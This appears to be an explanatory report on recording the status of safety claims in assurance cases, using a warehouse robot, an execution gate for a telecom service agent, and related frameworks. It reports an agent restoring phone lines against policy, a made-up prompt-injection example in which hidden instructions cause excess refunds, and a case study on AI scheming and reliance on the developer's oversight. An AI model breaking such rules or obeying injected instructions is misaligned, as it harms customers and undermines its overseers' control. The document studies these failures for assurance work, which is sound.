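*On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues, 2026) uses a safety margin to transfer a proof from a simple model to a more complex one. If the simple model has to stay half a metre from a shelf and the complex one can differ from it by 10 centimetres, the margin would be at least 10 centimetres. The proof requires the controls to keep reducing the mismatch, and the margin to grow fast enough with the mismatch to make up for any remaining error. The paper applies the method to a four-rotor drone flying among obstacles. But this drone is also described by equations, so the result for a physical drone would depend on how accurate those equations are.

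### Testing a new controller on the old one's data

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) does not use L or the simulation gap. Its method, Dejavu, is for a firm that already operates a safe controller and wants to replace it with one trained in simulation. Dejavu estimates the new controller's cost from records of the old one, before the new one has run outside simulation.

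Suppose that when the view is poor, the old controller drives on half the time and slows down half the time. Driving on has an average cost of 0.04 and slowing down has a cost of 0, so the overall average is 0.02. The new controller would drive on 75% of the time. Dejavu multiplies each recorded cost by the new controller's probability of taking that action divided by the old controller's, which is 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5 for driving on. The average becomes 0.5 × 1.5 × 0.04 = 0.03, which is the average cost the new controller would incur.

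Dejavu allows for chance by using a series of imaginary bets. For each possible value of the average cost, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the recorded costs will be lower than that value. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The testers therefore reject every value at which the gambler reaches 20 units, and the highest remaining value is their upper limit. The 5% bound holds however long the betting continues, so the testers may check the limit after each batch of data and stop as soon as it is low enough, whereas the zero-failure limits need a stopping rule fixed in advance.

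A firm that keeps testing new controllers will eventually approve a bad one by chance unless it makes the tests stricter. The simplest version of this scheme gives successive tests 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on of the total permitted probability of error. With a total of 5%, the first three tests get 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%, and the sum never exceeds 5% however many tests follow. Dejavu saves data by passing a test's share on to later tests when a controller succeeds, and by reusing the records when one fails.

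Tangri and Calliess report that results on three benchmarks, with deliberately inaccurate simulators, support the theory. A poor simulator increases the amount of data needed but does not weaken the guarantee. The guarantee does depend on other assumptions:

- The old controller is safe, and each cost has a known maximum.
- Nobody used the old controller's records to train or choose the new one.
- The old controller sometimes takes every action that the new one might take.
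- The multipliers have a known maximum. They build up over a run, so ten steps at 1.5 give a multiplier of about 58. Dejavu caps them, and if the cap is too low, the estimated cost may be too low as well.
- The records come from the environment in which the new controller will work.

The last assumption means records from the first warehouse could not establish that a new controller is safe at the site with reflective jackets. The limit also applies only to the average cost, so it does not rule out a rare, serious accident.

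### Why language models usually lack a measure of the gap

A robot's state can be written as a list of positions and speeds, with a meaningful distance between any two states. Text has no comparable distance that reliably predicts how a model's behaviour will change. "Delete the backups" and "Do not delete the backups" differ by two words but call for opposite actions. An L large enough to cover such cases could make the bound useless. Engineers also have no equations for how millions of users will respond to a model and to one another.

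Dejavu's approach is also hard to apply to language models. They produce text in many small pieces called tokens, and the multiplier for an answer is the product of the multipliers for its tokens. If a new model were 10% more likely than the old one to choose each of 500 tokens in an answer, the multiplier for that answer would exceed 10²⁰. The testers would also need to give each conversation a numerical score for harm, and people may disagree about how harmful an answer is.

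Developers can use another language model to play the part of the users, but then they need to know whether results with simulated users transfer to real ones. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that predict the consequences of actions, points out that a physics simulator may come with explicit conditions for its validity, while a learned simulator depends on its data and on how well it generalises. The value of a simulated evaluation also depends on how well the simulated conditions cover real use and on whether the evaluator is independent enough of the system, since two language models trained on similar text may have the same blind spots.

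Instead of measuring the gap between testing and deployment, developers can test on samples of real requests, release a model to a small group first, and monitor what happens. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar approach for aircraft. When an aircraft type enters service, it needs assurance only for the first few months and the first few aircraft, and experience from that period then supports wider use. If assessors are 95% confident beforehand that the system has no critical faults, and it then runs for a period without failure, it is likely to run for about ten times that period without a critical failure.

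The 95% is harder to justify for language models. For aircraft software, it comes from a detailed understanding of the design, which Bloomfield and Rushby say may be missing in systems that use machine learning. A staged release still limits how many people a failure can harm, and it provides evidence from real use. But evidence from one stage applies to the next only if the users, tools and incentives stay similar, so a successful trial with 1,000 volunteers may provide little evidence that the model is safe when people set out to misuse it.

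### What an open entry must state

An entry for an open claim should tell the reader what is missing and what the firm will refrain from doing in the meantime. The new-site claim could have this entry:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Trials with people in reflective clothing, under the new site's lighting |
| Possible consequence | The robot hits a person at up to 1.5 metres per second |
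| Owner | The head of testing, by name |
| Test that would settle it | 2,995 independent encounters, representative of the new site, with every person reported at least 0.8 metres ahead |
| Use withheld until then | Driving in any aisle that is open to staff |

The owner needs the budget and authority to get the test done. The firm should also decide in advance which result would lead it to reject the claim, or it could keep a failing claim open indefinitely by asking for more trials. If nobody knows the possible consequence, the firm should record that in the entry and withhold more uses rather than fewer.

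While the claim is open, the robot could work at night behind locked gates, because that use does not depend on the detector finding anyone. If the firm lets the robot drive among staff before the test is complete, it has accepted a risk it has not assessed.

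## How to record the status of each claim

An entry for an open claim lists what is missing and which uses the firm withholds in the meantime. The other claims need entries too, so that readers can tell which are supported by a theorem and which by a set of trials. Two common notations, SACM and GSN, have marks for the state of a claim, but these marks omit most of the information the four labels are meant to convey.

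### Marks in existing notations

The Object Management Group's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026), or SACM, is a standard format that lets software tools store and exchange assurance cases. The Object Management Group (OMG) is a consortium that publishes standards for modelling software and systems. Version 2.3, from October 2023, is still the formal version, and OMG released version 2.4 as a beta in September 2026.

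Version 2.3 of OMG's *SACM Argumentation Metamodel* defines six declarations, and every claim has one of them. In a GSN diagram, each claim is called a goal and sits in a rectangle, and circles at the bottom name the evidence. Writers put an assumption in an oval marked with an A. A small hollow diamond under a goal marks it as undeveloped, which means the writer has deliberately left it without support for now.

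| SACM declaration | Meaning | GSN equivalent | Nearest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| asserted | The author puts the claim forward (the default) | Plain goal | Any of the four |
| needsSupport | The author has yet to supply further argument or evidence | Goal with a hollow diamond | Open |
| assumed | The author takes the claim as true without supporting it | Oval marked A | None, but claims that rely on it are conditional |
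| axiomatic | The author considers the claim true without any argument | None | None |
| defeated | Counter-evidence or a counter-argument defeats the claim | None in the basic notation | None, or open |
| asCited | The claim takes its declaration from a claim that it cites | Away goal, which repeats a goal from another part of the case | The label of the cited claim |

The robot's speed, stopping and detection claims would all be marked "asserted" in SACM and drawn as plain rectangles in GSN. These marks would not show that the speed claim rests on a proof, the stopping claim on premises about the floor and the detector, and the detection claim on 3,000 trials. A reader could recover much of this by following the links from each claim to its evidence. SACM also has a link for preconditions, described in OMG's *SACM Argumentation Metamodel*, so a writer could attach the friction requirement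 to the stopping claim. But a claim with no support can also be marked "asserted", because SACM allows incomplete cases.

An "axiomatic" claim has no supporting argument because its author thinks it needs none. The term therefore means nearly the opposite of *proved*, which describes a claim supported by a proof, though the two can look like a match. "Axiomatic" has the same meaning in Lean.

The marks for missing support are narrower than *open*. A claim with conflicting trial results is open, but it already has evidence attached, so its author may well leave it as "asserted". "Defeated" is too broad, because it can cover both a false claim and a claim that has merely lost its support.

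### Why one column is not enough

One weakness of the four labels is that a claim can fit two of them. *Proved* and *validated* name a kind of support, while *conditional* and *open* mean that the claim still needs something. If the engineers check the stopping-distance calculation in a proof assistant, for example, the stopping claim has a checked proof but also depends on premises about friction and detection, so it fits both *proved* and *conditional*.

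With a single column, the firm has to label the stopping claim *conditional*, since the rest of the case relies on the robot stopping. But a claim that rests on a few brake tests on a dry floor would get the same label, so a reader could not tell the two apart. Similarly, the new-site claim would still be *open* after 50 clean trials with reflective jackets, like a claim that nobody has tested.

SACM's developers have run into the same difficulty. OMG's *SACM 2.4 RTF*, a list of issues for the next version, includes a December 2025 objection from Robert Martin of MITRE, a US research organisation. He objected that "defeated" and "asCited" are "orthogonal ideas" that do not belong in the list of declarations. For example, a claim could be both assumed and defeated, but in version 2.3 the writer must choose one. A draft annex, OMG's *Transformation from SACM 2.3 to SACM 2.4*, reduces the list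 to "axiomatic", "assumed" and "asserted". Writers would record separately whether an element needs development or has been defeated.

Separate fields can also allow invalid combinations. An early draft of SACM had one yes-or-no attribute for "assumed" and another for "to be supported". In *ARM*, a comment on that draft, Emmet pointed out that the format allowed both to be true at once, though they never should be. Anyone who splits a status into two columns should therefore state which combinations make sense.

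For the four labels, one column can hold the kind of support and the other what the claim still needs. The label follows from the two entries:

| Kind of support | Needs nothing more within its scope | Needs named premises to hold | Needs more or better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked proof | Proved | Conditional | Open |
| Tests or operating record | Validated | Conditional | Open |
| Neither | Not allowed | Not allowed | Open |

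The stopping claim now has "checked proof" in one column and "named premises" in the other. A claim can have a proof and still be open, like the eleven results in Coelho's library whose proofs assumed their own conclusions. If a claim needs both premises and evidence, the firm should list both and label the claim *open*.

The single-word label still helps readers scan a hundred claims. A spreadsheet can work it out from the two columns, so an engineer who wants a better label has to change an entry that others can check.

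Some claims fit the scheme badly. For example, the claim that the firm has identified all the important hazards usually rests on expert review, which is neither a proof nor a test, so it would be *open* even after a very thorough review. This status is appropriate because developers cannot know that their list of hazards is complete. The firm can still use the evidence field to name the experts, so that readers can judge their work.

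In *Advanced Arguments*, an optional part of OMG's draft of SACM 2.4, writers can attach values for the strength of belief in a claim and define their own declarations. A firm could use these to encode the four labels, but people at other firms would need its definitions to understand them.

### The fields of a claim-status table

A row needs more than the two columns, because "validated by tests" means little without the wording of the claim and the test conditions. The table below covers the robot's four claims, with nine fields for each and the label that follows from them. The whole example is invented, including the release numbers, owners and dates.

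| Field | Speed claim | Stopping claim | Detection claim | New-site claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | The control model never commands more than 1.5 metres per second | The robot stops before it reaches a person, if the premises below hold | The detector misses at most 1 in 1,000 people in the robot's path | The detector reports at least 999 in 1,000 people, each at least 0.8 metres ahead |
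| Scope | Control model 7, with exact arithmetic | Robot with its standard brakes and tyres | Detector release 4, test site, ordinary work clothes | Detector release 4, new site, reflective jackets |
| Kind of support | Checked proof | Checked proof | Tests | None under these conditions |
| Premises | None about the outside world | Speed at most 1.5 metres per second; report at least 0.8 metres ahead; braking within 0.3 seconds; friction at least 0.4; level floor; brakes that use all the grip | None beyond the scope | None beyond the scope |
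| Evidence | Proof file and list of axioms | Proof file and stopping-distance formula | Log of 3,000 clean trials, each in a new scene | None |
| Missing support | None | Evidence for each premise | None at this threshold | 2,995 independent encounters at the new site |
| Owner | Head of control software | Head of safety | Head of testing | Head of testing |
| Date | Checked 4 May 2026 | Checked 11 May 2026 | Trials from March to May 2026 | Opened 1 June 2026 |
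| Not claimed | The software or the robot keeps to this speed | The premises hold in any particular warehouse | The detector reports people early enough for the robot to stop | The robot can work among staff at the new site |
| Label | Proved | Conditional | Validated | Open |

Filling in the table reveals two gaps that the labels alone don't show. The stopping claim assumes that the robot keeps to 1.5 metres per second. The speed claim covers this only for the control model, and the assumption is false for the real robot until the engineers fix the rounding error in its software.

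The other gap is that the log does not record how many of the 3,000 reports came at least 0.8 metres ahead. If the firm kept video of the trials, it could check the video and score the trials again. Otherwise it has to repeat them.

Each claim should be recorded in the exact wording of the theorem or test plan, including any numbers. For example, "The detector reliably finds people" is too vague to record as the detection claim because it doesn't specify a miss rate or what result would count as failure. If a brochure needs a shorter sentence, somebody should check that the table supports it.

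**Scope.** One sentence can cover the five parts of a scope:

*This claim covers [version] in [environment], with [people or inputs], during [period], and concerns [kind of failure].*

For the detection claim, the sentence could read: "This claim covers failures by release 4 of the detector to report adults in ordinary work clothes at the test site, in the lighting of the trials, from March to May 2026." A firm that wants to rely on the claim in December then has to explain why nothing relevant has changed since May. A scratched camera lens would be a relevant change.

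A scope statement is precise enough if two people would apply it the same way. The firm could describe ten encounters to two colleagues and ask which ones the claim covers. The person encountered might be crouching in one, carrying a box that hides their body in another, and wearing a reflective jacket tied around the waist in a third. If the colleagues disagree about an encounter, the scope statement needs a few more words.

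**What is not claimed.** This field should list only the unclaimed conclusions that a reader would probably draw, because no firm can list everything it does not claim. For example, readers will assume that a robot with a proved speed limit keeps to the limit, but hardly any will assume that the proof covers theft. Missing support is different because it concerns the claim in the row itself. The detection claim has enough evidence for its own wording, but readers could easily mistake it for a claim about stopping.

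Each row should have an **owner** and a **date**. The owner answers for the row, even if other people look after the claim's premises. For example, the head of safety doesn't clean the warehouse floor but has to know whether somebody tests it after cleaning. The date should be that of the evidence, not the last edit, because otherwise correcting a spelling mistake would make old trials look recent.

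People who assess the same claim may disagree. OMG's draft for SACM 2.4 would let each assessor record gaps and judgements separately from the author's. An assessor who marks a claim as defeated could also record whether the reason is an opinion, the logic of the argument or a stated rule. In a simple table, the firm could put a dissenting assessment in an extra column instead of overwriting the earlier one.

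### A ledger for a telecom service agent

*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026), a preprint from October, applies a similar record to real data from τ²-bench, a public benchmark in which a language model works as a customer service agent for a phone company. The agent can look up accounts, restore suspended lines and sell extra data, and a second language model plays the customer. The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current models. It attempted each of 114 tasks four times, for a total of 456 runs.

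Huang used twenty rules from the company's policy and troubleshooting guide, with a human audit that repaired two of them. A program then counted the runs in which each rule applied and the runs in which the agent broke it. These are five of the twenty:

| Rule | Runs in which it applied | Runs in which the agent broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Make at most one tool call per message | 456 | 0 |
| Check data usage before selling extra data | 181 | 0 |
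| Check the bill again after a payment | 83 | 2 |
| Do not restore a line after reading that its contract has ended | 32 | 30 |
| Do not put text and a tool call in the same message | 456 | 452 |

An agent cannot break a rule that never applies, so a zero in the last column is not evidence of compliance if the middle column is also zero.

A second program, written separately from the same rules, agreed with the first on every rule in every run. This is good evidence that the code is correct, but since both programs used the same interpretation, it is no evidence that the rules match what the company meant.

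### Claim strength and status

Huang keeps the strength of a claim separate from its status. Strength depends on what a method can deliver, which may be an exact result for every run of a system under stated assumptions, a count on a named set of tests, a limit on a probability, or only a descriptive figure. Status depends on whether the evidence meets a standard set for the requirement. A requirement is "established" if the evidence meets the standard, "addressed but not established" if a method in use could decide it but the evidence falls short, and "unaddressed" if no method in use could decide it.

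The standard can require any of the first three strengths. For the count on a set of tests, Huang required at least one run in which the rule applied and none in which the agent broke it. One run is a very low minimum, but each of the seven rules that passed had applied in at least 83 runs. Huang treats a pass as a test result, not as proof that the agent follows the rule in general.

The ledger has more rows than the table below, which adds the nearest of the four labels:

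| Requirement | System | Evidence | Huang's status | Nearest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven rules that the agent never broke | Original | Counts on the 456 runs | Established on this set of runs | Validated |
| No restoration after reading that the contract has ended | Original | 30 violations | Addressed, not established | None, because the claim is false |
| No restoration after reading that the contract has ended | With a gate | How the gate works | Conditionally established | Conditional |
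| The other nineteen rules | With a gate | None | Addressed, no evidence | Open |
| No restoration if the contract has really ended | Either | None | Unaddressed | Open |
| A limit on the probability of breaking any rule | Original | None | Unaddressed | Open |

The status "Addressed, not established" can apply both to a requirement that the agent has violated 30 times and to one for which nobody has collected evidence. Each row of the ledger includes a reason that distinguishes these cases. A summary that lists only the status would omit this difference.

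### One rule in two systems

The rule about ended contracts shows why the scope should include the system. In one run, the agent looked up a suspended phone line and read that its contract had ended on 31 January 2025. After the customer's overdue bill was paid, the agent restored the line despite the ended contract, then transferred the customer to a human colleague. The benchmark gave this run full marks because it checked only for the transfer. It also passed 21 of the other 29 runs in which the agent broke the rule.

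An execution gate is a program that checks each tool call and blocks forbidden ones before they take effect. Huang's gate blocks a call to restore a line if the agent has already seen a record of an ended contract. When Huang replayed the recorded calls, the gate blocked all 30 violations.

The guarantee for the system with a gate follows from how the gate works, not from those 30 rejections. It holds provided that every restoration call passes through the gate, that the gate keeps track of the records the agent has read, and that the information it checks is still current when the call takes effect. If a developer gave the agent another way to restore lines, the guarantee would no longer apply. The claim is therefore *conditional*, like the guarantees that David and colleagues proved for monitored security agents.

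The replay could not show what the agent would do after a refusal, because the recorded conversations continue as if the line had been restored. The agent might apologise and transfer the customer, or it might tell the customer that the line works. Huang reports no runs with the gate in place, so there is no evidence that the system with the gate follows the other nineteen rules, including the seven that the agent never broke without it. The company would have to run the tests again after installing the gate.

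A gate also cannot enforce a rule that requires an action, such as "run a diagnostic after every repair", because it can refuse an action but cannot make the agent perform one.

Even a perfect gate would enforce only the rule about what the agent has read. The company presumably cares whether the contract has really ended, and a record may be out of date. Two runs could have identical logs even if the contract had ended in only one of them. A checker that uses only the logs cannot be right about both, so the rule that the contract must really have ended is unaddressed in both systems. To address it, the company would need another source of information, such as direct access to the signed contracts.

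### What a benchmark score leaves out

The runs that the benchmark passed despite a violation raise a more general problem. Let F be a failure on the benchmark and V a violation of a rule. Then

P(V) ≤ P(F) + P(V and not F).

More accurate benchmark testing improves the estimate of the first term but does not limit the second, which covers violations in runs that pass the benchmark. The second term was large in Huang's data, where 160 of the 225 runs that passed the benchmark broke at least one rule, not counting the formatting rule about text and tool calls in the same message.

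Huang also trained a simple monitor to predict from the early part of a run whether the agent would fail the benchmark. The monitor flagged 161 of the 231 failures but none of the 30 restorations after an ended contract, because its training data did not count those as failures. It was also a poor independent check on the benchmark, since both flagged the same 161 runs, when about 93 would be expected if they were independent. The evidence field should therefore state where a method's definition of failure came from, so that readers do not count one source twice.

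### The 49 runs that nothing flagged

Huang added the methods one at a time and counted the runs that at least one of them had flagged:

| Method added | What it looks for | Runs flagged so far |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Failure to reach the required result | 231 |
| Rule checker | Violations of nineteen rules | 391 |
| Support check | Actions that the agent's own information does not justify | 401 |
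| Monitor | Early signs of a benchmark failure | 407 |

Huang warns against treating the remaining 49 runs as evidence of compliance. Each method checks for one kind of problem, so a run with a problem that none of them checks for passes them all.

A run can be unflagged even though the agent broke one of the twenty rules. Huang left the formatting rule out of the flags because the agent broke it in 452 of the 456 runs. This was reasonable, since including it would have flagged nearly every run and made the comparison between the methods useless. But at most four runs followed that rule, so at least 45 of the 49 unflagged runs must have broken it.

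The 407 flagged runs may not all be failures either. Six of them passed the benchmark and were flagged only by the monitor, which Huang had set to allow false alarms in up to 10% of successful runs, so some of the six may have been successful. An independent audit of a sample of both flagged and unflagged runs would help settle how many runs failed.

### Two limits from the same clean record

The agent never made more than one tool call in a message, although that rule applied in all 456 runs. The zero-failure formula turns this record into an upper limit on how often the agent breaks the rule. If all 456 runs were independent, the 95% limit would be

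1 − 0.05^(1/456) ≈ 0.66%.

But the runs are four attempts at each of 114 tasks, and an agent that follows a rule on the first attempt will probably follow it on the next three. Huang therefore counts each task once, which gives

1 − 0.05^(1/114) ≈ 2.6%.

This is the same problem as running one warehouse scene 30 times, so a firm without evidence that the attempts are independent should use 2.6%. Even that figure is valid only if the 114 tasks are a fair sample of the agent's work. The benchmark does not specify how often each kind of request arises in a real phone company, so neither limit is an established rate for real customers.

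The limits also apply only to the wording of a rule. In all 181 runs where this rule applied, the agent checked data usage before selling extra data. In one of them, it read that the customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes, told the customer that there was plenty left, and then sold another gigabyte for two dollars. It had followed the rule, but checking the usage served no purpose. The support check flagged this run because the agent's reading contradicted the only reason for the sale. A better claim would be that the agent sells extra data only to customers who have run out, but following the rule in all 181 runs is not evidence for that claim.

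Huang's checks are simplified versions of the methods they represent. A language model, not a person, audited the rules for the support check. The study covers only one benchmark and one main configuration of the agent. Its counts are most useful as an example of how to keep such a ledger.

### Statuses and independence levels in *R-BED*

*R-BED*, the evaluation framework from November 2026, has four statuses, but they divide claims differently from the four labels.

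| Status in *R-BED* | When it applies | Nearest label |
|---|---|---|
| Supported (bounded) | The evidence is adequate for the stated population, versions, period and conditions | Proved, validated or conditional |
| Refuted | The evidence shows a violation | None |
| Unresolved | The evidence is missing, too uncertain, not independent enough or otherwise inadequate | Open |
| Not applicable | A written justification explains why the claim does not apply | None |

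"Supported" doesn't show whether the evidence is a proof or a test, so a reader would need another column for the kind of support. "Refuted" is a useful addition to the four labels. If the firm deletes a false claim's row, readers won't learn that the claim failed, so it is better to keep the row, mark the claim as withdrawn and give the date and reason. "Not applicable" is also useful, because an empty row doesn't show whether somebody considered the question or everybody forgot it.

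An invented example in *R-BED* shows how the statuses change. A customer service agent can issue refunds, and testers hide instructions in its documents to make it refund too much. The hidden instructions work in 3 of 20 attempts, which refutes the claim that such notes cannot override the refund policy. A related claim is that a separate server blocks refunds above the limit, with at most a 10% failure rate. In 25 forced attempts, no such refund goes through. But the upper limit on the failure rate is 13.7%, so this claim is unresolved. (The example uses a two-sided interval, but the zero-failure formula gives 11.3%, which is also too high.)

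The developers then add an independent check on the server, and reviewers from outside the team make 60 attempts. None succeeds, so the upper limit falls to 6% and the claim about the server becomes supported. The claim about hidden notes remains refuted because the notes still cause the agent to request the refunds. Huang's gate similarly blocks a forbidden action without changing the agent's tendency to attempt it.

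The source of the evidence matters as well as the result. *R-BED* has four levels of independence:

| Level | Who produced the evidence |
|---|---|
| I0 | The team that builds or operates the system |
| I1 | A separate team that reports to the same managers |
| I2 | An independent part of the organisation with its own reporting line |
| I3 | An outside party with no commercial interest in the result |

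The robot firm could add the level to its evidence field. If its own test department ran the 3,000 trials and reports to the head of engineering, the level would be I1. *R-BED* does not accept evidence from level I0 alone where severe or irreversible harm is possible.

A higher level of independence does not make the evidence correct, as *R-BED* acknowledges. An outside laboratory could repeat the firm's mistake of scoring late reports as successes. Independence between people also differs from independence between methods, which Huang examines. If an outside company trained a monitor on the same benchmark results, its work could be at level I3 and still add very little to those results.

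For the date field, *R-BED* suggests a review date, sometimes an expiry date, and a list of the components the evidence depends on. The effect of a change depends on its size and the component's importance. For a critical component, a patch calls for a review, a minor change calls for a new test, and a major change invalidates the evidence. A completely new detector would therefore return the robot's detection claim to *open*, but new paint on the robot would not. The scheme does not cover small patches that add up to a large change, so the firm would need its own limit for those.

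All of this is still a proposal. *R-BED* reports no empirical validation, and its only worked example uses invented figures. The paper lists seven hypotheses for others to test, but nobody has yet run the proposed studies. One hypothesis is that reviewers who look at the same evidence agree on its status more often than expected by chance, and another is that teams can complete the records at an acceptable cost.

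## How a conclusion inherits status, and how unsupported upgrades happen

A firm can make a mistake when it combines the rows of a claim-status table, even if every row is correct. The conclusion that the warehouse robot stops before it reaches a person depends on a theorem, several premises and 3,000 trials, so its label has to follow from their labels.

### The weakest-claim rule

A conclusion is no better supported than the weakest claim it needs. *Intrinsic Argument Strength in Structured Argumentation* (2021) gives a formal version of this rule, in which an argument is at most as strong as its weakest premise or inference rule. The reasoning step therefore needs support too. According to *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024), confidence in a conclusion depends on every premise and on the justification for the reasoning step, and the step's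 validity is undefined if no justification is stated.

The four labels do not form a single scale, so a firm needs to know what "weakest" means for them. It can go through this list and stop at the first line that applies:

1. The conclusion is *open* if it needs an open claim, or if nobody has justified the reasoning step.
2. It is *conditional* if a claim it needs has a premise that the rest of the case does not establish.
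3. It is *validated* if a claim it needs rests on tests.
4. It is *proved* if every claim it needs has a checked proof, and so does the step itself.

A conclusion also inherits every unestablished premise beneath it, even one several steps down. Lean's axiom report traces axioms through a proof automatically, but in most safety cases people have to copy the premises upward themselves. The conclusion covers only the versions, places and periods shared by all the necessary claims. If the detection trials ran from March to May and the friction tests ran only in May, the conclusion covers only May.

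*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes a similar rule for robots, with six levels of trustworthiness. A robot's level cannot exceed that of its least supported safety-critical dimension, so excellent task performance cannot make up for poor physical safeguards.

### The robot at the tested site

Suppose the firm goes back to the video of its 3,000 trials and finds that the detector reported every person at least 0.8 metres ahead. The 95% upper limit on missed or late reports is then 0.1%. The firm also measures friction in 600 encounters, drawn at random at the same site, and always finds at least 0.4. This gives an upper limit of 0.5% on encounters with too little friction. (The friction results are invented.) Together, the two problems affect at most

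0.1% + 0.5% = 0.6%

of encounters, even if they tend to occur together.

The confidence in the sum is lower than in either limit. Each calculation sets its limit too low at most 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one limit is too low is at most 10%. The firm can therefore have at least 90% confidence in the 0.6% sum. If it wants 95%, it can calculate each limit at 97.5% confidence, which raises the sum to about 0.74%.

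The 0.6% limit is *conditional* on the stopping claim's other premises (about speed, reaction time, a level floor and the brakes), because neither set of tests measured them. The speed proof covers only the control model, so the firm still has to fix the rounding error in the software and rely on the rest of the trusted base, such as the compiler and the chip.

With 200 encounters a day, 0.6% is more than one encounter a day. Not all of these would end in a collision, but the firm could not use this limit to claim that collisions are rare.

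At the new site, the conclusion stays *open* because it depends on the open claim about the detector. Measuring the friction there would be useful but would not change the label.

### Many small risks

The weakest-claim rule gives the right label but can hide a large risk. Suppose a conclusion needs 20 premises, and tests show that each fails in at most 0.5% of encounters. All 20 premises are *validated*, so the conclusion is too. But the failure rates can add up to 10%, so the label is correct only for the claim that at most 10% of encounters end in harm. The firm therefore has to state that number along with the label.

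Bloomfield and Rushby add up doubts in the same way when a reasoning step does not guarantee its conclusion, although they note that the result is often very cautious. They recommend giving every claim roughly the same high level of confidence. For example, if four claims each carry 1% doubt and a fifth carries 20%, the total is 24%. Removing all doubt from the first four would lower the total only to 20%, while halving the doubt about the fifth would lower it to 14%.

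### Alternative arguments

A weak claim does not limit a conclusion that can be supported without it. *AutoResearch* (Kumar, Lagun and colleagues, 2026) describes software that applies this exception to claims in research papers. For each claim, someone lists one or more sets of evidence, each sufficient to support it. The claim gets the level of the weakest item in its best intact set.

The robot firm might claim that its robot hits nobody during the night shift. One set of evidence covers detection, friction, speed and braking. A second set shows that the gates are locked and nobody is inside. If a new detector release makes the detection claim *open*, the second set still supports the conclusion.

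Two arguments can also support a conclusion better than either does alone, provided they do not fail for the same reason. Suppose the firm adds a bumper that cuts the motor's power on contact and fails to prevent injury in at most 1% of contacts. If this rate is the same whatever caused the contact, injuries occur in at most 1% of 0.6%, or 0.006%, of encounters. But on a slippery floor, the robot may keep sliding after the motor stops. If the bumper helps only when the detector was late, the limit falls only from 0.6% to 0.5% + 0.001%, or 0.501%.

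Testing a conclusion directly can also support it when a premise is weak. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that breaks an AI agent's work into claims and checks them. The software gives each intermediate claim the weakest status among its own checks and the claims it depends on. The final result is exempt from this rule because the software checks it separately against the task's requirements, and an agent can reach a correct result by faulty reasoning. Similarly, the robot firm could test complete stops with dummies. A long series of tests without a failure would support the conclusion for that site even if the firm had never measured the friction.

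### A valid argument whose premises do not hold

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. But a reader may apply a valid argument to a situation where its premises are false. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* shows how this could happen to RobotCorp, a robot maker invented for the paper.

RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 model to write software for robots that work near people. One risk is scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals that its users do not share. Google DeepMind had published a real safety case arguing that scheming could not cause severe harm when Google used its models internally. The RobotCorp team examined whether it could reuse this case. In simplified form, the argument is:

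- If the model works under Google's oversight, its scheming cannot cause severe harm.
- The model works under Google's oversight.
- Therefore, its scheming cannot cause severe harm.

The second premise is false at RobotCorp, because a customer gets the model without the people and systems that oversee it at Google. The argument is still valid, but it gives RobotCorp no assurance. Even if the premise were true, the conclusion would be too weak, because reviewers took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million.

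The team also found that parts of the case were less independent than they looked. The case treats stealth and situational awareness (a model's understanding of its own circumstances) as abilities that a model needs for scheming, so showing that the model lacks either one would be enough to rule out scheming. But both arguments relied on the same kind of simplified test, so one flaw in the method could defeat both.

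The team dropped the assumption about Google's oversight and planned its own controls, such as monitoring the generated code and shutting down affected systems. Nobody had yet gathered evidence that these controls would work, and the AI might act faster than people could respond, so the claim that the agent was safe to deploy remained *open*. The team therefore changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in the controls and in gathering the missing evidence. RobotCorp can reasonably make that investment decision while the claim is open.

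The paper recommends that AI developers publish the conditions under which their safety claims hold and what customers have to do to meet them. Safety standards for industrial, automotive and railway components already have similar arrangements. A customer could then copy the conditions into its own safety case as premises and check each one.

### The dispute over numerical confidence scores

Some researchers want to calculate a single number for confidence in the top claim. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) multiplies confidence in a sub-claim by confidence in the reasoning step, so 80% and 90% give 72%. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* uses subjective logic, which keeps uncertainty separate from belief and disbelief. *Certus* (2025) lets assessors describe their confidence in words such as "high". It represents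 these words as fuzzy sets, which have gradual boundaries, and combines them at each step using a chosen rule.

The score can depend on how the writer lays out the argument. Suppose an assessor gives 90% to a single reasoning step. If the writer splits the same reasoning into four smaller steps and the assessor gives each of them 90%, multiplying the scores gives 66%, even though the longer version may be easier to check.

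Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposals for quantifying confidence. Five used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another, and five used Dempster–Shafer theory, which can leave some belief unassigned, or a similar method. Graydon and Holloway showed that such methods can produce implausible results, and argued that they need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

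Bloomfield and Rushby still use numbers, but in a more limited way. They assess separately whether the argument is sound and apply Bayesian networks only to individual steps. They also want developers to use the numbers to find the parts of an unfinished case that need attention. This seems sensible, because a rough score can help a team decide what to work on next even if it is not accurate enough to justify deployment.

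A confidence score of 90% may also look like the 90% confidence in the robot's combined limit, which comes from counted trials and a stated formula. The score may come from somebody's judgement, so a safety case that includes both figures should give the source of each.

### Routes of silent upgrade

A silent upgrade is a change to a stronger status or wider scope without new evidence or a record of the change. It can happen when somebody shortens a sentence or copies it into another document.

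| Route | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A dropped condition | The robot stops in time if friction is at least 0.4 and the detector reports the person at least 0.8 metres ahead. | The robot stops in time. |
| A sample read as a population | The detector found the person in all 3,000 trials. | The detector finds everyone. |
| One version read as another | Release 4 of the detector passed its trials. | The detector passed its trials. (The robot now runs release 5.) |
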